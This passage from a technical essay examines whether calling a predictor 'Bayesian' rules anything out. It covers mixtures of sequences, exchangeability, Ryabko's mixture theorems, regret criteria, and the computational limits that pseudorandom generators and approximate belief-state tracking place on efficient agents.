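$$\xi(x_{1:n})=\sum_{\omega\text{ begins with }x_{1:n}}p(\omega)=p(x_{1:n}).$$

Updating is very simple here. Each observation eliminates the sequences it contradicts, and Bayes' rule rescales the rest. The probability that the next observation is $a$ is the share of the surviving weight on sequences that continue with $a$:

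$$\xi_t(a)=\frac{p(x_{<t}\,a)}{p(x_{<t})}=p_t(a).$$

For infinite sequences, an integral replaces the sum. The only exception is that Bayes' rule is undefined after a history to which $p$ gave probability zero. A positive lower bound on $p$'s probabilities rules out such histories.

Suppose a foolish predictor of three binary observations gives the first a 0.9 chance of being 1 and the second a 0.8 chance of differing from the first. It gives the third a 0.7 chance of being 1 if the first two match, and a 0.1 chance if they differ. The prior weight of the sequence 100 is then $0.9\times0.8\times0.9=0.648$, and the other sequences' weights are calculated the same way.

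| Sequence | Prior weight | Weight after a one | Weight after a one and a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.126 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 110 | 0.054 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.072 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.648 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 011 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0.072 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |

After a 1, the weights on 111 and 110 give a second 1 probability 0.20. After 10, the weight on 101 gives a final 1 probability 0.10. Both match the predictor's probabilities, as they must, because the prior is the predictor's predictions in another form. The predictor makes seven predictions, one for each possible history, and eight weights that sum to one contain seven free numbers.

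Relative to this mixture, the foolish predictor has zero per-step divergence after every history and zero regret on every sequence. So requiring an agent to be Bayesian for some prior excludes no agent, and if we can choose the mixture after seeing the agent, every agent meets both criteria exactly.

Even an agent that never learns is exactly Bayesian for some prior. For example, a uniform prior over all binary sequences gives every opening of length $n$ the same probability, $2^{-n}$, so its mixture predicts even odds at every step, whatever has happened so far.

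Some Bayesian statisticians accept this consequence. Berti and colleagues call an inference Bayesian if it treats the unknown quantity as random and conditions on what is known. By this definition, a forecaster who picks each prediction freely is "certainly Bayesian", whatever distribution the data have. "Bayesian" here describes how someone reasons about uncertainty, regardless of how well they predict.

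Suppose an agent forecasts the whole remaining future at each step. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, proves that any sequence of such forecasts is compatible with Bayesian updating, provided that each gives every possible future a positive probability. This holds even if Monday's forecast for Wednesday, once updated on Monday's weather, differs from Tuesday's forecast for Wednesday, because the agent may have learned something besides the recorded observations, as a weather forecaster does from stations around the world. For any outcomes and any such forecasts, Vovk constructs a probability space in which each forecast comes from conditioning on all the information available by then.

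### Which prior is the natural one?

The single-sequence prior feels like a cheat, and Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999) make this precise in *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*. They note that one distribution over sequences has infinitely many Bayesian representations, and ask which of them describes something an observer could learn.

The working paper *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* (1997) uses the example of a coin with unknown bias and a uniform prior over that bias. We can represent the coin's distribution as a mixture of coins with fixed biases, as a mixture of single sequences, or as a single hypothesis, Laplace's rule, with prior weight one. All three representations make the same predictions after every history.

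Jackson and colleagues impose two requirements on a representation. It must be *learnable*, meaning that an observer who knows only the overall distribution eventually makes nearly the same predictions as someone who knows which hypothesis is true. Its hypotheses must also be *sufficient for prediction*, meaning that early observations don't help someone who knows the true hypothesis forecast events far in the future.

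Single sequences are not learnable as hypotheses. Someone who knows the true sequence predicts every toss with certainty, and an observer can't get close to that however long they watch the coin. Laplace's rule as the only hypothesis is trivially learnable but not sufficient for prediction, because a long run of ones raises its probability of a one at any later toss. Splitting the coins into two hypotheses, "some bias below one half" and "some bias above one half", is also insufficient, because someone who knows which half is right must still estimate the bias. Coins with fixed biases are both learnable and sufficient for prediction.

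The main theorem covers distributions that satisfy a mixing condition, which means roughly that once an observer has seen enough, the next few observations carry almost no further information about the distant future. Every such distribution has a representation that meets both requirements, and any two such representations of the same distribution are equivalent in their long-run predictions. We construct one by conditioning on the events that no finite number of observations can determine. For the coin, these include events about the long-run frequency of ones, which equals the coin's bias.

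The mixing condition rules out processes that keep introducing something new. In the 1997 version's example, one coin supplies the tosses at steps 1, 4, 27, 256 and so on. A second coin supplies those at the corresponding positions among the remaining steps, a third does the same with the steps still left, and so on without end. Each coin's bias is drawn independently. Someone who knew all the biases would always have an advantage over the observer, because at a substantial share of steps the observer knows little about the coin in use.

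This theorem identifies which prior to attribute to an agent, and so what the agent treats as learnable, but it excludes few agents. Even the agent that predicts even odds forever has a natural representation, with a fair coin as its only hypothesis and nothing to learn.

### Priors over coins

Requiring a predictor to be Bayesian does rule out some predictors if the hypotheses are limited in advance. De Finetti's theorem is the classic example. A distribution over sequences is *exchangeable* if reordering the observations never changes a sequence's probability. De Finetti proved that an infinite binary sequence has an exchangeable distribution exactly when that distribution is a mixture of coins with fixed biases, and that the prior over biases is then unique. The prior need not correspond to any random event in the world. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian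 statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) gives the example of draws with replacement from an urn whose composition is fixed but unknown. Nobody drew the composition at random, and the prior describes only what the forecaster knows.

Fortini and Petrone also state what exchangeability requires of the predictions themselves. For binary observations there are two conditions. The prediction after any history must depend only on the numbers of zeros and ones, not on their order, and "a one, then a zero" must be as probable as "a zero, then a one" after every history $h$:

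$$p(1\mid h)\,p(0\mid h1)=p(0\mid h)\,p(1\mid h0).$$

No prior over biases can reproduce the foolish predictor's predictions, because the predictor gives 10 probability 0.72 and 01 probability 0.08, whereas any such prior gives them equal probability. Such a prior also cannot produce the gambler's fallacy of treating a one as less likely after seeing a one. The probability of a second one after a first is $\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]/\mathbb{E}[\theta]$, which is never below the prior mean $\mathbb{E}[\theta]$.

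A predictor can use only the counts of ones and zeros so far and still not be Bayesian for any prior over biases. Suppose it predicts a one with probability 2/3 when it has seen more ones than zeros, 1/3 when it has seen fewer, and 1/2 when the counts are equal. It gives 110 probability 1/9 but 101 only 1/12, whereas any prior over biases would give both the same probability because they have the same length and the same number of ones.

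Exchangeability also excludes some good predictors. The Markov version of Laplace's rule predicts a coin of any fixed bias well, but it gives 110 probability 1/12 and 101 probability 1/8. An experimenter could detect this difference by showing it the same tosses in a different order. But the predictor is excluded only if the match must be exact. On tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, its predictions approach those of Laplace's rule, so it still meets an approximate criterion.

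Weaker restrictions than exchangeability also rule out some predictors. Berti and colleagues discuss sequences that are *conditionally identically distributed*, which means that at any time the forecaster gives the next observation the same probabilities as every later one. A predictor that moves its probability of a one a tenth of the way toward each new observation satisfies this condition but isn't exchangeable, because it gives recent observations more weight than old ones. The foolish predictor fails even this condition, because before seeing anything it implies a 0.9 chance that the first observation is a one and a 0.26 chance that the second is.

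### Matching a predictor with a mixture over a given class

De Finetti's theorem concerns one class of hypotheses and an exact match. For an arbitrary class we can ask for less, namely a mixture over the class that predicts about as well as $p$ when a member of the class generates the data. Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, proves that one always exists. For any class and any predictor $p$, some mixture $\xi$ of countably many members of the class satisfies

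$$D(\mu_{1:n}\,\|\,\xi_{1:n})\le D(\mu_{1:n}\,\|\,p_{1:n})+8\log n+O(\log\log n)$$

for every hypothesis $\mu$ in the class and every $n$. After a million observations, the term $8\log n$ is 159 bits, or 0.00016 bits per observation. The theorem makes no assumptions about the class, which can be uncountable and so varied that nothing predicts all its members well. Ryabko's long-run result, mentioned earlier, comes from *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) and covered only classes for which some predictor's average extra loss goes to zero. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) removed that limitation.

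Ryabko illustrates the result with a class in which each hypothesis is a single binary sequence whose frequency of ones tends to 1/3. A coin of bias 1/3 loses about 0.918 bits per step on each of these sequences. A countable mixture of them can do as well, even though the class is uncountable and each hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty, because only the first $n$ bits matter at time $n$. About $2^{0.918n}$ prefixes of length $n$ have roughly the right share of ones. If we choose one sequence from the class for each such prefix and divide the weight equally, each prefix gets a probability of about $2^{-0.918n}$, for a loss of about 0.918 bits per step. Doing this for every $n$, with slowly falling weights on the lengths, adds only a term of order $\log n$ to the cumulative loss.

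The general proof also works one length at a time. For a fixed length $n$ and number $r$, the slice of a hypothesis $\mu$ is the set of length-$n$ sequences to which $\mu$ gives about $2^r$ times the probability that $p$ does. We can ignore sequences to which $\mu$ gives less than $1/n$ of $p$'s probability, because their total probability under $\mu$ is at most $1/n$.

We now pick hypotheses one at a time, each time choosing the one whose slice adds the most probability under $p$ to what the earlier slices cover. The added pieces don't overlap, and their probabilities under $p$ never increase, so after $m$ picks the uncovered part of any slice has probability at most about $1/m$ under $p$. Under the slice's own hypothesis $\mu$, this part has probability at most about $2^r/m$, which is negligible once $m$ reaches about $n^2 2^r$.

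So about $n^2 2^r$ hypotheses are enough, and each can have a prior weight of about $2^{-r}/n^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Each hypothesis gives the sequences in its slice about $2^r$ times the probability that $p$ gives them. The factors $2^{-r}$ and $2^r$ cancel, so the mixture gives every covered sequence at least $p$'s probability divided by a power of $n$. This adds at most a multiple of $\log n$ to the log loss. Averaging over all lengths and all values of $r$ adds a few more multiples, which brings the total to $8\log n$.

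The gap cannot shrink to a constant for every class. Ryabko shows this with a class used earlier, the binary sequences that are all zeros from some point on. A fair-coin predictor loses exactly $n$ bits on the first $n$ observations of each. The $2^{n-1}$ openings of length $n$ that end in a one share the prior weight of the sequences whose last one comes at step $n$ or later. That weight goes to zero as $n$ grows, because all the weights sum to one. So for any constant, once $n$ is large enough, the mixture's loss on some sequence in the class exceeds the fair coin's by more than that constant.

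Ryabko presents the theorem as a strong form of what decision theorists call a complete-class theorem. It gives a designer a good reason to build a Bayes mixture, because some prior will do nearly as well as any rival on the class. It does not describe the rival. In terms of regret against the mixture, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R_n(p)]\ge -8\log n-O(\log\log n),$$

so $p$ cannot be much better than this mixture. The regret criterion requires the opposite, that $p$ not be much worse. If the class contains only a fair coin, the only mixture is the fair coin. It does at least as well as the earlier predictor that always gives a one probability 0.55, as the theorem promises, but that predictor's regret still grows linearly. That some mixture does as well as $p$ is no evidence that $p$ is near a mixture.

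### When the data come from outside the class

Ryabko's second theorem allows the data to come from any source, not just a member of the class, and measures regret against the best hypothesis in the class for that data. In *Things Bayes can't do*, Ryabko (2016) constructs a class for which some predictor has sublinear regret on every source, but every mixture over the class has linear regret on some source, whether its prior is discrete or not.

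Each observation in the construction is 0, 1 or 2. For each binary sequence $x$ in which the frequency of 1s tends to 1/3 quickly enough, the class contains a hypothesis $\mu_x$. As long as the observations match $x$, $\mu_x$ assigns probability 1/3 to 1 and 2/3 to 0. After the first mismatch, it assigns probability 1 to 2 at every step.

If the data is one of these sequences, $x$, the best hypothesis, $\mu_x$, loses about 0.918 bits per step. An ordinary coin of bias 1/3, which is not in the class, loses the same amount on every such sequence, and its predictions do not depend on $x$. On any other data, the hypotheses in the class do badly unless the observations turn into an unbroken run of 2s. Ryabko averages the coin with a component that predicts such runs and with uniform guessing, which adds less than two bits of loss in total on the original sequences.

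A mixture over the class cannot do what the coin does. Write $\beta$ for the coin's probabilities and $W(x_{<n})$ for the prior weight of the hypotheses whose own sequence begins with $x_{<n}$. All other hypotheses have already predicted a 2 that did not come, so

$$\xi(x_{1:n})=\beta(x_{1:n})\,W(x_{<n}).$$

The factor $\beta(x_{1:n})$ adds 0.918 bits per step to the loss. The factor $W(x_{<n})$ adds at least another 0.918 on average, because the prior has to divide a total weight of one among about $2^{0.918n}$ typical openings. The mixture's average loss over typical sequences is therefore at least 1.837 bits per step, compared with 1.585 for uniform guessing among the three symbols.

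For example, if the prior weights follow the coin's own probabilities, then after each zero, a third of the surviving weight belongs to hypotheses whose own sequence had a one at that step. Those hypotheses now predict a 2, so the mixture assigns probability 1/3 to a 2. After each one, it assigns probability 2/3 to a 2. No 2 ever appears, but these probabilities never shrink, because each new observation contradicts the sequences of more hypotheses, which then predict a 2.

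The $\log(1/w_\mu)$ bound rules this out for countable classes, so every counterexample must be an uncountable class. The bound allows it there because no prior can give positive weight to every member of an uncountable class.

Using the sequences themselves as hypotheses would have solved the problem, because that class contains the truth. A mixture over it loses only about 0.918 bits per step, as in the earlier example. Ryabko concludes that a modeller should choose a class large enough to include the source of the data, even if that makes a low loss unattainable, because if the class excludes the source, every combination of its members may be useless.

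The coin in this example is also exactly Bayesian, since it is a mixture of single sequences. Its regret relative to a mixture over Ryabko's class is about $-0.918$ bits per step or lower, on average over typical sequences. It therefore meets the one-sided regret criterion relative to mixtures whose predictions are very different from its own, as the Markov rule does on the alternating sequence. With the prior that follows the coin's probabilities, the total variation between the coin's predictions and the mixture's averages about 0.44 per step.

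### Before or after seeing the agent

The more of the mixture we fix in advance, the more we rule out by claiming that a predictor is Bayesian. Over twenty binary observations, a predictor makes 1,048,575 predictions, one for each possible history. If we can choose any class and prior, we can fit all of them. If we fix the class to be coins of constant bias but leave the prior open, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many ones it contains, so twenty free numbers determine all the predictions. If we fix the prior too, every prediction is determined in advance.

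Fixing only the class still allows predictors that ignore evidence. A predictor that always assigns probability 0.55 to a one is exactly Bayesian for a prior with all its weight on the bias 0.55. Its expected regret against Laplace's mixture, fixed in advance, grows by about 0.29 bits per toss in the long run. The foolish predictor has no regret against the prior we built from its own predictions, but its expected regret against Laplace's mixture is 1.93 bits over three tosses.

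Requiring the prior to give every hypothesis positive weight is not enough either. Ryabko considers hypotheses that each predict $k$ zeros and then ones forever, for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. The data are an endless sequence of zeros, which none of the hypotheses predicts. On the first thousand zeros, the mixture loses 10.7 bits if the weights fall like $1/k^2$ and 999 bits if they fall like $2^{-k}$. An agent that loses 500 bits on those thousand zeros has a regret of about 489 bits against the first mixture and about −499 bits against the second, although both mixtures use the same hypotheses.

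When the class and the prior are fixed in advance, an agent can therefore fail the regret criterion, and bad predictors do. The criterion does not distinguish among competent predictors, because in the realizable case they all meet it in expectation.

A middle course is to fit a prior with few parameters to some of an agent's predictions and check it on the rest. Suppose we allow only priors whose mixtures add $a$ imaginary ones and $b$ imaginary zeros to the counts. KT assigns probability 1/2 to a one at first and 3/4 after a single one, which forces $a=b=\tfrac12$. The fitted prior then implies 5/6 after two ones and 7/8 after three, which matches KT's predictions. The Markov version of Laplace's rule assigns 1/2 at first and 1/2 again after a single one. The only prior that fits both numbers is the limiting case, certainty that the coin is fair, which implies 1/2 forever. But the Markov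 version assigns 2/3 after a second one, so the fit fails on the third prediction.

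## Can an agent with limited computation meet either criterion?

The triviality charge rests on the assumption that competent predictors are easy to obtain. In the realizable case, the Bayes mixture is always competent, but it and every other predictor whose extra loss over the truth grows sublinearly may take far too long to compute. The criteria would then exclude agents that predict as well as their computing power allows.

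### The cost of updating

Bayes' rule is simple arithmetic, but it becomes hard to apply exactly when there are many hypotheses or states. For the two coins that swap at random, updating the belief state takes a few multiplications. A hidden state of 100 yes-or-no variables has about $10^{30}$ possible values, and an exact belief state needs a probability for each. If the variables were independent, one number per variable would be enough, but independence rarely lasts. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, give an example in which the variables start out independent and each directly affects only a few others, yet they are all correlated by the third step.

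An agent can try to avoid the full table by sampling. Before it observes anything, 10,000 random draws from the mixture estimate the probability of an event with a standard error of at most 0.005. After it observes a history, only the draws that reproduce that history count, and a particular history of 50 fair coin tosses appears about once in $10^{15}$ draws. Better samplers solve many such problems, but Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that posterior and marginal probabilities are intractable to compute in general, whether exactly or by sampling.

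Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximating a Bayesian calculation doesn't in general remove its difficulty. They are answering cognitive scientists who defend Bayesian models by saying that minds only approximate the calculations. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the most probable way to assign true or false to all the hypotheses, given the evidence. This problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast algorithm for every case would also give fast algorithms for a large family of notoriously difficult problems. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is at least some fixed $q$ between 0 and 1.

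Both versions concern the choice of an explanation, whereas the per-step and regret criteria concern the probability of the next observation. If every plausible explanation predicts rain, an agent can predict rain without finding the best one. Computing marginal probabilities is closer to what the criteria require, but its intractability is also a worst-case result. Kwisthout and colleagues point out that an approximation algorithm may be fast and perform well on a restricted set of inputs. Finding the most probable explanation becomes tractable when the network of dependencies has bounded treewidth, which roughly means that it resembles a tree.

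Expected regret is an average over the histories that the mixture generates, and a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on nearly all of these histories. To show that efficient agents fail the criteria, we therefore need a mixture whose predictions are hard to approximate on typical histories.

### A mixture over pseudorandom sequences

A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3, ... with the seed as the key. Suppose the seed has 128 bits. Let each hypothesis be the sequence that one seed produces, and give all $2^{128}$ hypotheses equal weight.

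The dominance bound limits the mixture's total loss to 128 bits on any of these sequences. Most of that loss comes early, because each observation eliminates about half of the remaining seeds. After 140 observations, the chance that any wrong seed still fits the data is about one in 4,000, so from then on the mixture assigns a probability near 1 to one value of each bit, and that value is nearly always correct. A machine that tested a billion billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to make these predictions by trying every seed.

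A predictor that always gives even odds fails both criteria by a wide margin. It loses exactly 10,000 bits on the first 10,000 observations, so its regret against the mixture is at least 9,872 bits. After about the first 140 steps, it usually differs from the mixture by about 0.5 in total variation and one bit in KL divergence.

No efficient predictor can do much better. On real coin tosses, any predictor's total loss falls below 9,980 bits with probability at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, by the earlier argument bounding how far a rival can beat the mixture. If an efficient predictor's loss fell below 9,980 bits noticeably more often on the generator's output than on coin tosses, we could run it on a string and guess "generator" whenever its total loss was below 9,980 bits. But by definition, no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from coin tosses.

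The example therefore rests on a security assumption. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it in terms of a test's *advantage*, the difference between its chances of answering "generator" on generated strings and on coin tosses. For a seed of $k$ bits, every polynomial-time test must have an advantage $\varepsilon(k)$ that shrinks faster than one over any power of $k$. They prove that the best polynomial-time model of the generator's $n$ output bits then has an expected loss above

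$$n-2-n\,\varepsilon(k),$$

although the output contains only $k$ bits of entropy. By "best" they mean the lowest sum of program length and expected loss, and the program that achieves it is little longer than a description of a fair coin. An efficient observer has almost nothing to learn from the data.

A claim about unlimited sequences needs a family of generators with growing seeds. If the seed were fixed at 128 bits, trying every seed would take an enormous but fixed amount of time, so on a long enough sequence an agent could finish the search, predict perfectly afterwards, and stop accumulating regret. Suppose instead that the data come in blocks, and block $j$ uses a fresh seed of $j$ bits to produce $j^2$ observations. After 1,000 blocks there are about 334 million observations but only 500,500 seed bits, so a predictor with unlimited computation can keep its average loss to about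 0.0015 bits per observation. An efficient agent might find the seeds shorter than 128 bits, but those blocks contain only 0.2% of the observations. On the rest it loses about one bit per observation, so its regret grows linearly.

A theorem that Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved in 1990 connects the generator to a much wider class of mixtures. It concerns *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can invert on more than a negligible share of random inputs. Pseudorandom generators exist if one-way functions do. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) restates the theorem in terms of *universal extrapolation*, the ability to take the output of any efficient randomized program and draw, with almost the right probabilities, random bits that could have produced it.

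If the program first picks a hypothesis from the prior and then generates observations, drawing such bits amounts to sampling from the posterior. Running the program onward from those bits gives a sample of the next observation, and many samples give an estimate of the mixture's prediction. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that universal extrapolation is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist, where "possible" means that it works at infinitely many input lengths. So if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient agent can approximate any mixture that an efficient program can sample, at least at those lengths, but if they do exist, there are some such mixtures it cannot approximate.

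*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) shows that the existence of one-way functions is also equivalent to every efficient algorithm failing on a noticeable share of strings when it tries to find the length of the shortest program that quickly prints them. The same assumption therefore limits agents that look for the simplest explanation of their data.

### Competent relative to whom?

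The fair-coin predictor fails both criteria on the generator's output, even though no efficient agent beats it by more than about two bits. It is not competent by the definition used so far, because its extra loss over the true sequence grows linearly. That definition does not depend on what the agent can compute. If "competent" instead means "about as good as any agent with the same computing power", then the regret criterion excludes some competent agents, so the label "approximately Bayesian" is no longer trivial.

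This is a weak defence of the label, however, because the fair-coin predictor fails only for lack of computing power. Restricting the mixture to hypotheses that are easy to compute would not help, since each sequence in the example is already easy to compute from its seed and the difficulty lies in averaging over $2^{128}$ of them.

Jeffreys's law also has a version for efficient agents. The earlier proof used a third forecaster who announces the geometric mean of two predictions, and this forecaster is efficient whenever the two predictors are. Suppose two efficient predictors each have an expected loss of at most 10,010 bits on the 10,000 generated bits. The third forecaster's expected loss is at least 9,998 bits, ignoring the negligible advantage, so its expected lead over each predictor is at most 12 bits. The root-mean-square total variation between the two predictors is then at most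 0.041, so they agree closely even though both remain about 0.5 away from the mixture.

If an efficient agent can compute the mixture, the mixture is one of the predictors that must agree, and the charge of triviality applies again. It also applies if we judge closeness only by efficient tests, instead of by total variation, which covers every possible test, including ones that would take trillions of years. The fair coin then counts as close to the generator mixture, and agents that predict as well as their computation allows are again approximately Bayesian. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses a comparison weaker than total variation for language models. It proves that a model trained to nearly minimal next-token loss produces continuations that no recurrent neural network (one that updates a fixed-size memory after each symbol) below a given size can distinguish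 from the real text over a set number of tokens.

### Simplifying the belief state

An agent with limited computation can compute many useful mixtures, at least approximately. Boyen and Koller study an agent that knows the rules of a process and must track its hidden state. The ideal predictor is the exact filter, which is a Bayes mixture over the possible hidden histories. The agent simplifies its belief state after every observation, for instance by storing each variable's probabilities separately and treating the variables as independent. For 100 yes-or-no variables, it then needs to store only 100 numbers.

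Every simplification adds an error, so the errors could build up over time. They don't if the hidden state changes randomly enough. Write $T(j\mid i)$ for the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The *mixing rate* is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states:

$$\gamma=\min_{i,i'}\sum_j\min\big(T(j\mid i),\,T(j\mid i')\big).$$

For the two coins that swap with probability 0.1, the overlap is $\gamma = 0.1+0.1 = 0.2$. Boyen and Koller prove that a transition multiplies the KL divergence between any two belief states by at most $1-\gamma$. The proof splits each transition into two cases. With probability $\gamma$, both belief states move to the same distribution, which erases the difference between them. Otherwise, the transition cannot increase the divergence.

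Suppose the exact belief gives the 0.8 coin a probability of 0.8 and the approximate belief gives it 0.5. The divergence is 0.278 bits. After the possible swap, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.5, and the divergence is 0.173 bits, below the guaranteed maximum of 0.222.

The next observation may push the two beliefs apart, but on average it does not, provided that the process itself generates the observations. If each simplification adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the divergence from the exact belief state, the expected error at any time is at most

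$$\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon+\dots=\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ bits and $\gamma=0.2$, the expected divergence never exceeds 0.005 bits. The next-observation predictions diverge no more than the belief states that produce them, so the agent meets the per-step criterion with a fixed tolerance, on average over histories. But while the transitions reduce old errors, each simplification adds a new one. The bound therefore allows regret to grow linearly, up to 5,000 bits after a million steps. If the agent made its representation more detailed over time, so that the error added at step $t$ shrank like $1/t$, its regret would grow only like $\ln n$.

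The guarantee holds only on average, so the error can be large after a very unlikely run of observations, although later transitions shrink it. The mixing rate can also be tiny for a process with many parts. Twenty independent variables that each flip with probability 0.1 have a mixing rate of 0.2 separately but at most about 0.0001 together, which raises the bound from $5\varepsilon$ to about $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$. Boyen and Koller show that the better rate applies if the approximate belief state treats the parts as independent, even if the exact belief state does not. When the parts influence one another, the rate falls, especially if one part influences many others. On models of a water purification plant and of freeway traffic, their method was orders of magnitude faster than exact updating, with a small loss of accuracy.

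The most important limit for Bayesian learning is that fixed hypotheses don't mix. If the coins never swap, the hidden state is the coin's identity, $\gamma$ is zero, and the bound $\varepsilon/\gamma$ is infinite. An agent that rounds a small posterior probability down to zero can then permanently rule out the true hypothesis. The contraction argument shows how an agent can track a changing world with little computation when it knows the rules, but not how it can learn the rules with little computation.

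Later work replaces some of these conditions. *A perturbation theory for Feynman-Kac models and their particle interpretations* (2026) proves a bound for the linearized Kalman filter, which tracks a moving object by treating its motion as linear. The filter's total variation distance from the exact filter stays below a fixed level at all times, and this level is lower when the true motion is closer to linear. The bound holds for every sequence of observations that stays near the predicted path, not just on average.

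Informative observations can also replace mixing. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) proves that belief states with different starting points converge exponentially fast if different beliefs about the state always imply sufficiently different observations. This holds however the process moves. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) requires only a rule that guesses the state from one observation and is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state. For the two coins, guessing the coin that favours the observed outcome gives $\rho=0.8$, and the chance that nine guesses in a row are wrong is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million.

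If the agent knew which recent guess was the last correct one, it could start from that state and compute its current belief exactly from the observations and actions that followed. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. Together with the recent observations and actions, these few probabilities approximate the full belief state. Dobson and colleagues show that this works even for processes in which the effect of the starting belief fades slowly.

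### Predicting from a short window

An agent can also predict a hidden Markov process well without tracking any belief state. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, consider a predictor that uses only the last $\ell$ observations, but knows how often each observation follows each possible window. If the process has $m$ hidden states, its average KL divergence from the optimal predictor, which knows the process and sees the whole past, is at most $(\log m)/\ell$. A window of

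$$\ell=\frac{\log m}{\varepsilon}$$

observations therefore guarantees an average error of at most $\varepsilon$. For 1,024 hidden states and an error of 0.1 bits, the window is 100 observations.

The proof resembles that of the dominance bound. We divide time into blocks of $\ell$ steps and consider a predictor that discards all earlier observations at the start of each block. Those observations help predict the block only through what they reveal about the hidden state at its start. That state has $m$ possible values, so discarding them adds at most $\log m$ to the expected loss over the block. At every step, the sliding window contains at least as many observations as the block predictor uses. The sliding-window predictor's extra expected loss per block is therefore no greater, and dividing by $\ell$ gives the bound.

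The argument doesn't require mixing. Suppose a source repeats a random string of a million bits forever. Its starting position determines its position at every later time, so its mixing rate is zero. But a window of 50 bits almost certainly occurs only once in the string, so it determines the position and the next bit.

*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) describes guarantees for finite windows as apparently hopeless unless old information loses its importance. This seems to conflict with the result above, but that result concerns average prediction error, while the paper concerns choosing actions. Information from the distant past that affects many predictions soon shows up in recent observations, and losing information that affects few predictions adds little to the average error. But an agent choosing actions may need that rarely useful information.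 Sharan and colleagues suggest that their result may count against average error as a measure, and propose scoring predictors at selected steps instead.

A predictor with a fixed window has a fixed average error. It is close to the optimal predictor at most steps, but in the 1,024-state example the bound allows 100,000 bits of regret over a million steps. Regret does grow linearly on some processes. Sharan and colleagues construct hidden Markov models on which every predictor with a window shorter than a constant multiple of $(\log m)/\varepsilon$ has an average error of at least $\varepsilon$. A predictor must therefore keep lengthening its window to guarantee sublinear regret.

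How fast the window must grow depends on the process. Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, show that the error falls exponentially with window length if the effect of a wrong starting belief fades fast enough. They also construct a transformer that makes the windowed prediction using one more layer than there are observations in the window. They assume that the probability of every observation stays above a fixed positive minimum. Under this assumption, a window that grows like a large enough multiple of $\log t$ keeps expected regret bounded.

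### Learning the window's statistics

So far the window predictor has used the true frequencies. An agent that must learn them needs a table with a row for every possible window, which means $2^{100}$ rows for windows of 100 binary observations. Sharan and colleagues prove that simple counting works with about $d^{\,c(\log m)/\varepsilon}$ observations, where $d$ is the number of possible observations and $c$ is a constant. Their guarantee for the learned predictor covers total variation but not KL divergence, because counting, like the maximum-likelihood plug-in, gives probability zero to anything new.

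*Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (Han, Jiang and Wu, 2024) closes this gap by adding one to every count and letting the window grow like $\log n$. For fixed numbers of states and symbols, the expected KL divergence from the true next-step distribution falls like $1/\log n$, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. An agent that predicts this way at every step has expected extra loss of order $n/\log n$, which is sublinear, so it meets the regret criterion in expectation.

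When the numbers of states and symbols are small, an agent can compute a Bayes mixture exactly. Han and colleagues use a mixture with uniform priors over the transition and observation probabilities. Two hidden states allow $2^n$ hidden sequences, but the mixture's probability for a sequence depends only on how often each transition and each pairing of state and observation occurs. Grouping the sequences by these counts leaves only polynomially many cases in $n$. The mixture's extra loss over the true process grows only like $\log n$. The running time is a power of $n$ whose exponent grows like $k^2+k\ell$ for $k$ states and $\ell$ symbols, so the method soon becomes impractical as $k$ and $\ell$ increase.

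Hidden Markov models with more states can contain cryptographic problems. In a simplified version of one of Han and colleagues' constructions, the source produces 2,000 random bits and then one more bit, which indicates whether the number of ones at certain secret positions was odd, but is wrong 5% of the time. The source then repeats the cycle with new random bits and the same secret positions. About 8,000 hidden states can generate this process. Finding the secret positions is an instance of *learning parity with noise*, which cryptographers conjecture to be infeasible for long secrets.

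A mixture over all possible secrets has a cumulative log loss at most 2,000 bits higher than that of the true source. An efficient agent that cannot find the secret gives even odds at every step, which is correct for the random bits but adds 0.714 bits of avoidable loss at each report. Its average KL divergence from the true source is only 0.00036 bits per step, yet after a billion steps its regret against the mixture is about 355,000 bits. Once the mixture has identified the secret, the two predictors agree on 2,000 of every 2,001 steps and differ by 0.45 in total variation on the remaining step.

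## Can tests fixed in advance separate Bayesian prediction from good prediction?

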